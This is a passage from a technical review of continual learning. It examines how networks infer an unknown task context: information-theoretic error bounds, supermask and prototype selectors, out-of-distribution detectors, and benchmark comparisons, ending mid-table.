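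The calculation changes if one context is rare. Suppose it accounts for 1% of inputs and the cue is still right 90% of the time. When the cue points to the rare context, that context's probability rises from 1% to only 8.3%, because false alarms from the common context outnumber correct cues by eleven to one. To maximize accuracy, a system should then ignore the cue and always use the common policy. This loses 0.05 points of accuracy averaged over all inputs, but the system gets every rare-context input wrong where the policies differ.

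On the inputs where the policies differ, the cue lowers the unavoidable log loss from 0.081 to 0.056 bits because it makes the probabilities more accurate, but it doesn't change any decision. A decision would change only if one kind of error mattered much more than the other, or if further cues or repeated observations strengthened the evidence.

### From bits to mistakes

Fano's inequality converts missing information into a minimum error rate. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it by asking how much uncertainty remains about the truth once we have seen a guess. Suppose there are K possible contexts and the guess is wrong with probability P. We can start by asking whether the guess is right. The answer to that yes-or-no question carries h(P) bits, where h(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P), and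 this is never more than 1. If the guess is wrong, K − 1 possibilities remain, and telling them apart takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits. So

H(T | guess) ≤ h(P) + P log₂(K − 1).

For equally likely contexts, replacing h(P) with its maximum of 1 and log₂(K − 1) with the slightly larger log₂ K gives the more common form,

P ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ K,

where I is the number of bits that the guess carries about the context. A guess can't carry more information than the input it came from, so the limit holds for any algorithm.

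In the gate with 100 masks, picking the right one takes log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. If the selector gets only 3 bits about the context from the image, it must choose the wrong mask at least 40% of the time, however it is designed.

The common form is useless for two contexts because its right-hand side is never above zero. Scarlett and Cevher recommend the full inequality in that case, where it becomes h(P) ≥ 1 − I. The 90% cue carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, so the smallest error rate that satisfies the inequality is 10%. Following the cue achieves this rate, so the limit is attainable in this case.

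### A preprint that claims more than it proves

Cheng (2026), in *Context Channel Capacity*, uses Fano's inequality to argue that a network's architecture decides whether it forgets. The central quantity, C, is the greatest amount of information that can pass from a context signal to the weights the network uses for prediction. A network that uses the same weights for every input has C = 0. A hypernetwork, which generates another network's weights from a context signal, can have a high C. Cheng's main theorem is that, with K equally likely contexts,

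forgetting ≥ (1 − C / log₂ K) × maximal forgetting,

where "maximal" means keeping only the latest context. A corollary follows: if C = 0, forgetting is maximal whatever the learning algorithm.

The last step of Cheng's proof is invalid. He first uses Fano's inequality correctly to show that, with K contexts, the error rate is at least (log₂ K − C − 1) / log₂(K − 1). He then drops the −1, saying this "tightens the bound". Dropping it makes the lower bound larger, which is a stronger claim and needs its own proof. In an appendix, he defends the step by noting that the 1 becomes negligible when there are many contexts, but the experiments use only five, and the 1 is not negligible next to log₂ 5, which is about 2.32.

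The stronger version, which omits the −1, is false. With five contexts and C = 0, it gives a minimum error rate of 100%, although blind guessing would be right a fifth of the time. The valid formula gives a minimum of 66%.

Restoring the −1 would not fix the theorem, because the proof also assumes that a network can learn the context only through its weights. The image can also provide the context. A network with fixed weights can respond differently to a 0 and a 2 because the two images differ, which is how joint training does so well on Split MNIST without a label. Cheng's own results on Split MNIST also contradict the corollary. The table gives the share of accuracy forgotten and the final accuracy, in per cent.

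| Method | Measured use of a context signal | Forgetting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | none | 97.1 | 18.7 |
| EWC | none | 97.6 | 18.9 |
| Learning without Forgetting | none | 54.8 | 24.2 |
| Experience replay | none | 12.5 | 85.9 |
| CFlow | none | 6.1 | 92.4 |
| Hypernetwork with true context | high | 0.0 | 98.8 |

With C = 0, forgetting should be about 97% in each of the first five rows, but experience replay forgets only 12.5%. Cheng explains that replay revisits old data and so relaxes the constraint of sequential learning. That is true, but the theorem and its corollary contain no exception for replay. Learning without Forgetting also falls far short of maximal forgetting, even though it stores no old images.

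The comparison in the last row changes both the training order and the architecture, so it doesn't show that the context signal prevents forgetting either. Cheng trained the hypernetworks on all five contexts jointly, so they had no earlier tasks to forget, while the EWC network learned the contexts one after another.

If a system can reach the right weights only through a selector, as with the gate, the selector still needs enough information about the context, and Fano's inequality with the −1 term included sets the minimum error rate. Cheng also proposes a good practical test, in which a trained system is given the wrong context to see how far its accuracy falls. The hypernetwork's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 1.2%. CFlow, which receives a context signal as one of its inputs, stayed at 92.4%, so it was not using the signal.

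Cheng's preprint reports experiments on CIFAR-10, split into five pairs of classes. A hypernetwork given the true context scored 77.7%, while one that inferred the context from the average and variance of the pixels in a batch of images scored 54.4%. Cheng reports that a "gradient context encoder" scored 77.0%, narrowing the gap from 23.3 points to 0.7.

That encoder computes how a set of base weights would have to change to fit some sample images better, and uses the direction of that change to identify the context. Computing the direction requires the correct class of each sample, even at test time, as Cheng acknowledges. Each class belongs to only one pair, so a sample labelled "cat" already identifies the context. When Cheng replaced the true classes with the network's own guesses, the cosine similarity between the directions for different contexts rose from −0.19 to 0.95, making them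 almost identical. The 0.7-point gap was therefore measured on a system that receives the context label in another form. The gap was still 23.3 points for the hypernetwork that received only the images.

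## How can a network select its own task, and what does the selection cost in computation?

A selector lowers a system's accuracy when it picks the wrong context. Even when it is right, it uses resources, since it may have to run extra networks for each input or store extra components for each context. A developer can sometimes trade resources for accuracy, for example by running every subnetwork instead of guessing which one to run. This only works if comparing the subnetworks reveals which one is right.

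### Trying every subnetwork

The most direct method runs an input through every context's subnetwork and keeps the answer from the most confident one. The usual measure of confidence is the entropy of the output,

H(p) = −Σⱼ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the probability the subnetwork gives to class j. Low entropy means high confidence.

Suppose the input is an image of a 2. The subnetwork for 2 and 3 gives the 2 a probability of 90%, so its entropy is 0.469 bits. The subnetwork for 0 and 1 splits its probability 60–40, so its entropy is 0.971 bits, and the selector correctly chooses the first subnetwork over the second. But the subnetwork for 6 and 7, which was never trained on a 2, might give 7 a probability of 99%. Its entropy would then be only 0.081 bits, and the selector would choose it instead.

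With k contexts, this method takes k forward passes per input. Running them in parallel saves time but takes more memory. Wortsman and colleagues tried this by copying each image once per context, so 16 images and 250 contexts made a batch of 4,000.

Storing the subnetworks can take little memory. Wortsman and colleagues' system, Supermasks in Superposition (SupSup), starts from a network with random weights and never changes them. For each context, training only learns a supermask, which specifies the connections to keep. Learning a new mask leaves the old ones untouched, so the system forgets nothing. The system also doesn't need to store the weights, because the seed of the random number generator can reproduce them.

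When ImageNet was split into 100 contexts and the context label was supplied, masks totaling 195 million bytes, or about 2 megabytes per context, gave an average accuracy of 89.58%. A separate network for each context gave 92.55% but took about 10.2 billion bytes, or 102 megabytes per context. Wortsman and colleagues estimate that applying a mask adds only about 1% to the time of a forward pass in a network of this size, but finding the right mask still takes a lot of computation.

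### One gradient for all the masks

SupSup avoids the k forward passes by blending all the masks into one network. For an input x, the blended network computes

p(α) = f(x, W ⊙ Σᵢ αᵢMᵢ),

where W holds the fixed weights, Mᵢ is the mask for context i, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and the mixing weights αᵢ all start at 1/k. A connection that appears in 30 of 100 masks therefore operates at 30% of its strength.

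The system then computes the entropy of the blended output and its gradient with respect to each αᵢ, which shows how quickly the entropy would fall if mask i had slightly more influence. The One-Shot version picks the mask with the steepest fall. This takes one forward and one backward pass, plus another forward pass through the chosen mask to get the answer. The Binary version discards the less helpful half of the masks, rescales the remaining αᵢ and repeats until one mask is left, which takes about 12 rounds for 2,500 masks.

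One-Shot requires more computation than its number of passes suggests. The gradient has one component per mask, and computing each component means going through that mask's entries, so some of the work still grows with the number of contexts. This extra work is relatively small in a convolutional network, because a forward pass uses each weight at many positions in the image. In a fully connected network processing one image, the extra work takes roughly as many multiplications per mask as running the image through that mask. One-Shot then saves little arithmetic, although a computer can do the work all at once.

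One-Shot can also choose a different mask from the full search. Consider a single layer with two outputs, where blending masks averages their scores. Suppose that for some image, three masks produce gaps of −4, 3 and 2 between the first output's score and the second's. The full search runs each mask separately and picks the first, whose output is the most confident because its gap is the largest in size. One-Shot starts from the equal blend, where the gap is 1/3, slightly favouring the first output. It picks the second mask because adding weight to that mask widens the gap fastest. Adding weight to the first mask would initially narrow the gap and make the output less certain.

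The shortcut worked very well on permuted MNIST. Wortsman and colleagues trained masks for 2,500 scrambles on a network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, then used One-Shot to infer the scramble from a single image. Accuracy was 93.45%, compared with 94.71% for separately trained networks, even though the system was in effect choosing among 25,000 combinations of scramble and digit. The 1.26-point gap also includes any accuracy lost by training masks instead of ordinary networks, so selection errors probably account for only part of it.

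This result depended on giving the network more outputs than there are digits. Training lowers the scores of the unused outputs only on images from the mask's own context. On other images these scores may stay high, which gives the selector extra evidence. In a larger network with 250 scrambles, One-Shot reached 95.66% with 200 outputs but only 57.03% with 25. Picking the mask that lowers the unused outputs fastest, instead of the one that lowers entropy fastest, raised the 25-output figure to 88.19%. The smaller network scored 92.94% even with 25 outputs and the entropy rule, so the number of outputs needed depends on the architecture.

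Wortsman and colleagues also applied One-Shot to BatchE, a method that rescales one shared set of weights differently for each context. After 250 scrambles, BatchE scored 92.32% when given the context label but 55.74% when One-Shot had to infer the context from a single image. The scrambles were as easy to tell apart as before, but the entropy of BatchE's output identified them much less reliably.

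SupSup can also train without context labels. It converts the entropy gradients into shares that add up to one, and if the masks' shares are nearly equal, it treats the data as a new context and creates a mask. It does this when the largest share is less than 1.125 times an equal share. With 100 masks, an equal share is 1%, so the largest must be below 1.125%. On permuted MNIST, SupSup applied this rule every 100 training batches and scored 93.46% after 1,000 permutations, almost the same as with context labels in training. Accuracy fell to 92.54% by the 2,500th permutation, when SupSup reached its limit of 2,500 masks.

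The list of masks still grows with the number of contexts. To avoid this, Wortsman and colleagues stored the masks in a Hopfield network, a memory of fixed size that holds patterns as low points of an energy function. The system starts from an average of all the masks and adjusts it by gradient descent to lower both the Hopfield network's energy and the entropy of the output. On Split MNIST it converged on the right mask in about 30 steps, and average accuracy was 97.43%. The method saves memory but needs more time and data, because recovering a mask took a full pass through the test images in batches of 64. The Hopfield network also grows with the square of the mask's length, so the masks had to switch whole units on and off instead of individual connections.

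### Confident mistakes on photographs

Scrambles are unrelated to one another, so a mask trained on one is unlikely to give confident predictions on another. Photographs share edges, textures and shapes, so a subnetwork trained to separate cats from dogs may classify a deer as a dog with high confidence. Kim and colleagues (2022) tested supermasks on ordinary images, one at a time. For the unlabelled condition, they ran every subnetwork and picked the class with the highest raw score across all of them. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

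| Benchmark | Label supplied | Highest score across all subnetworks | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 contexts | 99.6 | 70.1 | 29.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 contexts | 96.6 | 62.4 | 34.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 contexts | 87.9 | 44.6 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 contexts | 91.6 | 34.7 | 56.9 |

The last two rows use the same photographs. With 20 contexts instead of 10, each subnetwork has five classes to separate, which raises accuracy when the label is available. Without the label, the selector has to compare twice as many subnetworks, and accuracy falls by almost ten points.

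One-Shot did worse still. On CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues reported 50.2% accuracy with it and 62.6% when they compared all the outputs (they give slightly different figures for the latter in two places). The difference of about 12 points may not come entirely from using fewer forward passes, because the two methods also measure confidence differently, one by entropy and the other by the raw score. The choice of measure alone can affect accuracy. For a hypernetwork on the same benchmark, selecting the context by entropy gave 49.34% and taking the highest score gave 53.4%.

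Entropy discards the overall level of a subnetwork's raw scores, because it is computed from probabilities, which within a context depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 10 and 5 for two classes give the same probabilities as scores of 5 and 0. The overall level is useful evidence if subnetworks tend to respond more strongly to familiar images, though separately trained subnetworks may not share a scale.

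Wortsman and colleagues acknowledge that their method of selecting a task fails when a network is overconfident about the wrong one. More computation wouldn't solve this. Running all five subnetworks on CIFAR-10 still left accuracy 34 points lower than when the label was given, so most of the loss came from what the subnetworks had learned. One remedy is to train each subnetwork to reject images from other contexts.

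### A separate recogniser

A system can use a separate component to recognise the context before running a task network, rather than comparing the task networks' confidence. In *Expert Gate* (2017), Aljundi, Chakravarty and Tuytelaars train one autoencoder per context. An autoencoder compresses an input into a short code and tries to reconstruct the input from that code. One trained on photographs of flowers should reconstruct flowers better than cars. At test time, every autoencoder processes the image, and the system runs only the task network, or expert, whose autoencoder made the smallest reconstruction error.

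This method takes k passes through small autoencoders and one through a large expert network. It saves time whenever an autoencoder takes much less computation to run than an expert, and the system can leave the other experts in slower storage. However, the system must store both an autoencoder and an expert for every context.

Kim and colleagues report that Expert Gate reached only 43.2% accuracy on MNIST with five contexts of two digits each. The two digits in a pair are easy to tell apart, so this figure suggests that the gate found the right pair only a little over 43% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Reconstruction error depends on how simple an image is as well as how familiar it is. A handwritten 1 is little more than one stroke, so an autoencoder trained on other digits may reproduce it well. The method should work better when contexts look very different, as flowers and cars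 do.

A single network that predicts the context would need only one extra pass, however many contexts there were. But it has to learn the contexts one after another, so training it is again a class-incremental problem. For one such system, CCG, Kim and colleagues list results of 97.3% on the same MNIST benchmark and 70.1% on CIFAR-10. They copied these figures from the original paper because its code was unavailable, so the set-ups may differ.

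### Matching a stored prototype

A recogniser can use less computation by storing one summary of each context, called a prototype, and assigning a new input to the nearest one. The prototype is often an average of training inputs, so the system computes it once and never retrains it. Memory grows by one vector per context. Comparing an input with a thousand vectors takes far less time than running a thousand networks.

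In *Avoiding Catastrophe*, Iyer and colleagues (2022) used this method to test gating with an inferred context. They modelled their network on active dendrites, branches of a biological neuron that can respond on their own to patterns of input. Each artificial unit has several dendritic segments that respond to a context vector, and the strongest response raises or lowers the unit's activity. Only the most active units in each layer stay on, so different contexts use different, partly overlapping sets of units. This resembles the gate of Masse and colleagues, except that the network learns the sets instead of having them assigned at random.

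On permuted MNIST, the context vector for each scramble was the average of its training images. At test time, the network received the stored average closest to the test image, so it needed no outside signal to identify the scramble. Permuted MNIST suits this selector very well because each scramble moves the images' blank edges to different places, which makes its average distinctive.

An average is less useful when a context contains unrelated things. Suppose a single number describes each image, and context A has classes at 0 and 10, while context B has classes at 8 and 14. The prototypes are the averages, 5 and 11. An image at 10 belongs to A, but it is 5 away from A's prototype and only 1 away from B's, so the selector picks B. Storing a prototype for every class would fix this case but use more memory. The random groups of classes in Split CIFAR-100 have the same problem, because the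 average of a maple, a clock and a shark resembles none of them.

Recent systems usually compare features from a large pre-trained network instead of raw pixels. *GAP-Prompt* (Dang, Bui and colleagues, 2026) freezes such a network and learns a key and a small set of prompts for each context. The prompts are extra vectors that steer the network's processing. To classify an image, the system first runs the frozen network without prompts to get a description of the image, then matches this description to a key and runs the network again with the corresponding prompts. This takes two passes through the large network, regardless of the number of contexts. The system also blends in prompts from other contexts, with weights that depend on the image, so it doesn't rely entirely on one choice.

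*iGSP* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds an option for the selector to make no selection. It adapts CLIP, a pre-trained model that matches images with text, to 11 datasets, including aircraft, flowers, satellite images and handwritten digits. It attaches small trainable modules called experts to CLIP and learns a router for each dataset that selects which experts to use. Datasets can share experts, so memory grows more slowly than the number of contexts, and one layer used only seven experts after all 11 datasets.

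To choose a router without a label, iGSP stores a vector for each dataset, made by joining the average features of a batch of images to the average features of the dataset's class names. At test time, it builds a query vector the same way and finds the nearest stored vector, measuring distance as the sum of the absolute differences between entries. If the nearest vector is more than 10 away, iGSP uses the original CLIP model without any experts. Cui and colleagues measured distances between 1.7 and 7.0 for two batches from the same dataset.

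The fallback stops an expert trained on something else from handling unfamiliar inputs, but it depends on a threshold that Cui and colleagues set by hand, which they list as a limitation. If the threshold is too low, the system will discard useful experts on familiar inputs, and if it is too high, the wrong experts will handle unfamiliar ones.

Calling this method "ID-free" also overstates what it does, because the query includes the candidate class names. A list of aircraft models identifies the aircraft dataset before the system processes any images. The average accuracy of 86.7% across the 11 datasets is therefore weak evidence of how well iGSP would infer a context from images alone. For their class-incremental tests, in which the context really is unknown, Cui and colleagues replaced the set of routers with one router shared by all contexts.

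### Selecting during a single pass

Fu, Lou and Yu (2026), in *One Adapter, Many Tasks*, return to entropy but avoid running the network once per context. Their system, FACET, also starts from a frozen pre-trained image network. It adds one adapter, a small trainable module, to each of the network's blocks, and all contexts share these adapters. The context only determines how an adapter transforms its internal features z:

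z_c = z (Diag(s) + UVᵀ).

The vector s rescales each feature separately, and the small matrices U and V mix features together. All three depend on the context.

Each block also has a simple classifier that assigns a probability to every class learned so far. FACET groups these probabilities by context, computes the entropy within each group and uses the context with the lowest entropy. The selection therefore happens while the image passes through the network.

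Fu and colleagues compared the costs with those of three systems that keep a separate module for every context. They used 50 contexts from ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects) and 200 from a larger benchmark, OmniBenchmark-1K. Each cell below gives the figure for 50 contexts, then for 200.

| System | Trained parameters (millions) | Time per batch of 32 (ms) | Operations per image (billions) | Final accuracy (%) |
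|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACET | 10 / 23 | 29 / 37 | 37 / 40 | 76.63 / 65.95 |
| MIN | 135 / 1,832 | 44 / 141 | 55 / 108 | 75.72 / 62.50 |
| TUNA | 15 / 62 | 1,308 / 6,307 | 1,798 / 7,087 | 75.48 / 59.14 |
| MOS | 15 / 62 | 1,431 / 5,718 | 1,799 / 7,089 | 66.80 / 63.51 |

TUNA and MOS use about 36 billion operations per context, almost exactly what FACET uses for a whole image. In effect, they run the full network once for every context. MIN is much faster but needs far more memory, with over 1.8 billion trained parameters at 200 contexts. Neither the extra computation in TUNA and MOS nor the extra memory in MIN led to higher accuracy than FACET in these tests. FACET's requirements still rise slightly, because the classifiers in its blocks grow with the number of classes.

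Fu and colleagues compared several ways to choose the context on ImageNet-R with 20 contexts. Choosing by lowest entropy gave an accuracy of 79.97%. Choosing by highest raw score gave 79.33% with scores from the final classifier and 78.63% with scores from the classifiers inside the blocks. Feeding in the entropies of all the contexts, instead of choosing one, lowered accuracy to 77.85%. Supplying the true context gave 81.62%, only 1.65 points higher than choosing by lowest entropy.

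The loss was small even though the selector found the correct context for only 49.05% of images. To see how much the mistakes mattered, Fu and colleagues gave the same trained system random contexts, then contexts that were always wrong. The table gives percentages for ImageNet-R.

| Contexts | Context identified correctly | Accuracy: lowest entropy | Accuracy: true context | Accuracy: random context | Accuracy: always wrong |
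|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.83 | 80.66 | 86.38 | 78.07 | 77.54 |
| 20 | 49.05 | 79.97 | 81.62 | 75.80 | 75.49 |
| 50 | 15.21 | 76.63 | 78.72 | 76.59 | 76.47 |

With 50 contexts, the selector picked the right context more than seven times as often as chance, but this improved accuracy by only 0.04 points over a random choice. A wrong context does little damage because the frozen network supplies most of the features. Fu and colleagues also added noise to the context during training so that the system would tolerate mistakes. In the tests with 10 and 20 contexts, they combined the system's predictions with those the network made with its adapters switched off.

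FACET is thus almost the opposite of Masse and colleagues' gate, in which a wrong mask would make the answer little better than a guess. FACET tolerates bad selection by giving the context less influence, which also limits how much it can gain from good selection. With 20 contexts, it scored only about six points higher when it always had the right context than when it always had a wrong one.

The 1.65-point loss also reflects fewer effects of a missing label than the loss on Split CIFAR-100, where the label rules out classes as well. In FACET, the true context only changes how the adapters transform features, and the final classifier still chooses among all 200 classes.

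## How much of the loss disappears when each task model can reject foreign inputs?

Running every supermask on an image still lost 34 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, because the subnetworks often gave high scores to images from contexts they had never trained on. Kim and colleagues proved that having a good detector of foreign inputs for every context is enough for good context prediction, so they tried training each context's model as a detector too.

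An ordinary classifier cannot reject an image. One trained on cats and dogs must divide 100% probability between the two, and its training only rewards separating them. Suppose it relies on snout length, scaled so that a typical cat is at −1 and a typical dog at +1, and that its score for "dog" exceeds its score for "cat" by four times this value. It then gives a typical dog a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98.2%, of being a dog. It gives a deer with a snout length of 3 an even higher probability of being a dog, 99.999%.

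An extra output for "none of these" helps if training includes foreign images. *Class Incremental Learning with Task-Specific Batch Normalization and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives each context's output layer an "unknown" class and trains it on images from other contexts. Images from later contexts aren't available when the network learns its first one, so the method adjusts all the output layers again after each new context, using a balanced sample of stored images. At test time, the system picks the context whose output layer gives "unknown" the lowest probability.

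### Rotated images as foreign inputs

Kim and colleagues used a detector called CSI (contrasting shifted instances), which needs no images from other contexts. Instead, it rotates the context's own images and treats the rotated versions of a class as separate classes. It also uses contrastive learning, which makes the features of matching images more similar and those of other images less similar. A network has to represent more than snout length to tell an upright dog from one on its side, and the additional features may also separate dogs from deer.

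They combined CSI with SupSup and with HAT, a method that learns a mask of important units for each context and stops later training from changing them. Both methods almost eliminate forgetting, so most of their loss without the label comes from choosing the wrong context. The table shows results for HAT, in per cent. These networks had no pre-training and stored no old images.

| Benchmark | HAT: with label | HAT: without label | HAT: right context | HAT + CSI: with label | HAT + CSI: without label | HAT + CSI: right context |
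|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 contexts | 99.9 | 81.9 | 82 | 99.9 | 94.4 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 contexts | 96.7 | 62.7 | 65 | 98.7 | 87.8 | 89 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 contexts | 84.0 | 41.1 | 49 | 92.0 | 63.3 | 69 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 contexts | 85.0 | 25.6 | 30 | 94.3 | 54.6 | 58 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 5 contexts | 61.2 | 38.5 | 63 | 68.4 | 45.7 | 67 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10 contexts | 63.8 | 29.8 | 47 | 72.4 | 47.1 | 65 |

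The "right context" columns divide accuracy without the label by accuracy with it. Without the label, the system picks the class with the highest score across all contexts. If that class is correct, it also has the highest score within its own context, so the system would also classify the image correctly with the label. The ratio is therefore the share of images classified correctly with the label that the system also assigns to the right context without it. It doesn't count images that the system assigns to the right context but misclassifies.

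On CIFAR-100 with ten contexts, CSI reduced the accuracy lost without the context label from 42.9 points to 28.7, or by about a third. Accuracy without the label rose by 22.2 points. If the share of images assigned to the right context had stayed at 49%, better accuracy within contexts would have raised the score only from 41.1% to 45.0%. The other 18.3 points came from assigning more images to the right context. SupSup improved by about as much, and its share of correctly assigned images rose from 51% to 70%.

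On CIFAR-10, CSI removed about two thirds of the accuracy loss from having to infer the task. On Tiny ImageNet with five contexts, the loss was 22.7 points both with and without CSI, because CSI raised accuracy by the same amount whether the task was given or inferred. CSI still improved task selection slightly, from 63% to 67%.

Kim and colleagues also tested ODIN, a detector that needs no extra training. It divides a trained network's scores by a constant and changes each pixel slightly to make the top class more probable. The pixel changes tend to have more effect on familiar images. On CIFAR-100 with ten contexts, ODIN raised SupSup's accuracy without the context label from 44.58% to 46.74% and HAT's from 41.06% to 41.21%. CSI's much larger gains suggest that most of the improvement has to come from training better features.

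### Detectors on different scales

A detector's AUROC doesn't fully determine how well it will work in a selector. AUROC is calculated from one model's scores on different images, but a selector has to compare scores from different models on the same image. Adding 10 to every score from one context's model wouldn't change its AUROC, but it would make the selector send almost every image to that context.

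This partly happened with Learning without Forgetting, which favours recent contexts. Its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 88.30%, the highest of any method Kim and colleagues tested with ordinary training, but its accuracy without the label was only 45.26%. ODIN lowered the AUROC to 87.11% but raised accuracy to 51.82%, because dividing the scores by a constant partly corrected the bias.

Kim and colleagues corrected the scales directly by fitting a multiplier and a constant for each context on a small set of stored images. On CIFAR-100, the correction raised the accuracy of HAT with CSI from 63.3% to 65.2% with ten contexts and from 54.6% to 58.0% with twenty. On Tiny ImageNet with five contexts, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 51.7%. The whole gain came from better selection, as with other bias corrections.

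### Comparing a context with its alternatives

Lin and colleagues use a single measurement to illustrate why a selector should compare a context with its alternatives. In context A, the measurement follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while in the alternatives it has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Measurement | Density in A | Density in the alternatives | Ratio |
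|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 3.99 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.24 | almost 0 | about 3 × 10²⁰ |

The value 0 is ten times as likely under the alternatives as under A, while 1 almost certainly came from A. A detector that models only A would still treat 0 as more typical than 1. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no score separates the two groups with a higher AUROC than the likelihood ratio between A and the alternatives.

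Their system, TPL, estimates the ratio from the network's features in several steps:

1. Training starts from HAT, and each context's model gets an extra class for stored images from earlier contexts. TPL ignores this class at test time.
2. To estimate how well an image fits a context, TPL finds the nearest class average in that context. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much features normally vary in each direction, and a smaller distance gives a higher score.
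3. To estimate how well the image fits the alternatives, TPL measures its distance from the nearest stored images of other contexts. A larger distance raises the score for the context under consideration.
4. TPL adds these two parts to get a likelihood-ratio score, R. It combines R with M, the highest raw class score in the context, as log(eᴹ + eᴿ), after rescaling the parts to make them comparable. The larger of M and R has more influence, but both count.
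5. TPL divides the combined scores by 0.05 and converts them into context probabilities. A lead of 0.1 over a single rival becomes a lead of 2, which gives the leading context a probability of 88%. TPL multiplies each context's probability by the class probabilities within it and picks the class with the highest product.

If the system knew every density exactly in one shared feature space and the contexts were equally common, it would choose the same context using the ratio as using the density alone. For a given image, let pₜ be the density under context t and S the sum of these densities over all contexts. The ratio is proportional to pₜ/(S − pₜ), which increases with pₜ, so the context with the highest density also has the highest ratio. But TPL extracts different features for each context, and densities in different feature spaces aren't directly comparable. Ratios taken within each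 space can be compared across spaces, which probably explains part of their benefit.

Heidari, Veasey and Tepper (2026), in *The Geometry Is the Memory*, measure all their densities in one shared space and find the same limit for a related score. Subtracting the average log density of the other contexts never changed which context their system chose, but it did help the system recognise classes it had never learned, raising the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 75.6% to 85.7%.

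### What remains after the comparison

Lin and colleagues tested TPL on five splits of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They started from a pre-trained image network and stored 200 images for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for each of the other datasets. HAT averaged 63.41% accuracy without the task label. Adding the likelihood ratio alone raised the average to 71.25%, and adding the highest raw score alone raised it to 68.69%. With both, TPL reached 76.21%, compared with 81.27% for joint training.

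Replacing the highest raw score with the highest probability in the combined system lowered the average to 71.32%. This fits the earlier results for supermasks, where converting scores to probabilities discarded useful evidence about the context. The number of stored images mattered less, as TPL still averaged 75.56% with half as many.

TPL closed about 70% of the gap between HAT and joint training. This isn't the share of the loss from the missing label that TPL removed, because joint training didn't receive the label either. The gap includes only the accuracy lost by learning the contexts in sequence. It leaves out the accuracy lost because the question is harder without the label, which was 29 points on CIFAR-100 in the 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues.

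With fuller pre-training, TPL came even closer to joint training, at 85.22% compared with 87.08%. For the main experiments, Lin and colleagues had removed 389 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from the pre-training data because they were similar or identical to classes in the benchmarks. With those classes included, TPL's accuracy rose from 68.64% to 84.06% on Tiny ImageNet with five contexts, and from 76.53% to 82.43% on CIFAR-100 with ten. The 1.86-point gap from joint training is therefore weak evidence of how TPL would perform on classes that are new to the pre-trained network.

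Task models may be able to reject foreign inputs without training on stored images. Gupta, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained each context's model only on its own data, then added detectors for foreign inputs. They compared this system, BUILD, with MORE, which trains its models to reject stored images from other contexts. The table gives each system's best accuracy without the context label, in per cent.

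| System | Stored images | CIFAR-10, 5 contexts | CIFAR-100, 10 contexts | CIFAR-100, 20 contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORE | yes | 90.16 | 70.40 | 69.94 |
| MORE without its final adjustment | yes | 90.24 | 71.78 | 70.26 |
| BUILD | no | 89.86 | 73.47 | 68.98 |

These figures overstate the accuracy of all three systems, because each is the best result on the test images from 16 combinations of detector and score. On CIFAR-100 with ten contexts, MORE's accuracy fell from 70.40% to 4.70% when Gupta and colleagues replaced its usual score with one based on energy, a sum over all the class scores. BUILD reached 69.41% with the energy score, and its lowest accuracy with any combination was 56.98%.

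### Most confusable classes are in other contexts

Pre-trained networks now solve many contexts almost perfectly when given the context label. In *Task-Anchored Representation Shaping for Pre-Trained Model-Based Continual Learning*, Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026) find that accuracy with the label stays nearly flat as contexts accumulate. Without the label, the accuracy of context prediction falls sharply and ends up close to overall accuracy, so nearly all the remaining errors involve a class from the wrong context. They conclude that context inference has become a major bottleneck.

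Their results for TUNA, which combines an adapter for each context with a shared one, show how much this depends on the benchmark. The last column gives the share of errors that would fall in the wrong context if the system picked a wrong class at random. All figures except the number of contexts are percentages.

| Benchmark | Contexts | Right context | Right class | Errors in wrong context | Expected from random errors |
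|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 10 | 77.66 | 76.61 | 96 | 90 |
| ImageNet-A | 10 | 66.21 | 64.18 | 94 | 90 |
| ImageNet-R | 40 | 75.74 | 75.32 | 98 | 98 |
| VTAB | 5 | 98.28 | 91.80 | 21 | 82 |

On ImageNet-R, each context has only five of the 200 classes. For any image, 195 of the 199 wrong answers therefore belong to another context, so even random errors would make context prediction look like the bottleneck. The number of classes also explains the flat oracle curve, because a system given the context label always chooses among five classes. Without the label, the choice grows from five classes to 200, as it would for a jointly trained network.

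TUNA rarely picks the wrong context on VTAB, which draws on several quite different image collections. Most of its errors there are between classes in the same context, so a context label would help much less than on the other benchmarks. The difficulty on those benchmarks comes largely from dividing similar classes, such as the oaks and maples in CIFAR-100, among different contexts.

Xu and colleagues address this with a module called TAILS, which changes an image's features before classification instead of selecting a context. It stores the average features of each class and up to 20 individual examples, and summarises them by context. For a new image, it blends the most relevant summaries and uses the result to correct the image's features. TAILS raised TUNA's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 75.32% to 76.74%. On Stanford Cars, it raised the accuracy of a simple classifier that compares images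 with class averages from 37.68% to 64.39%. TAILS helps less when the original system already separates the classes well.

### Oracle, inference and joint training side by side

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, that Heidari and colleagues report for their system, ContLoRA, with the true context, with an inferred context and under joint training. For each context, ContLoRA adds a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights, to a frozen image network. To choose adapters, it models each class as a cloud around the class's average features, with the same shape for every class, and compares how well the image fits each context's clouds. It normally blends the adapters of the three best-fitting contexts.

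| Benchmark | True context | Inferred, one adapter | Inferred, three adapters | Joint training without label | First choice of context correct |
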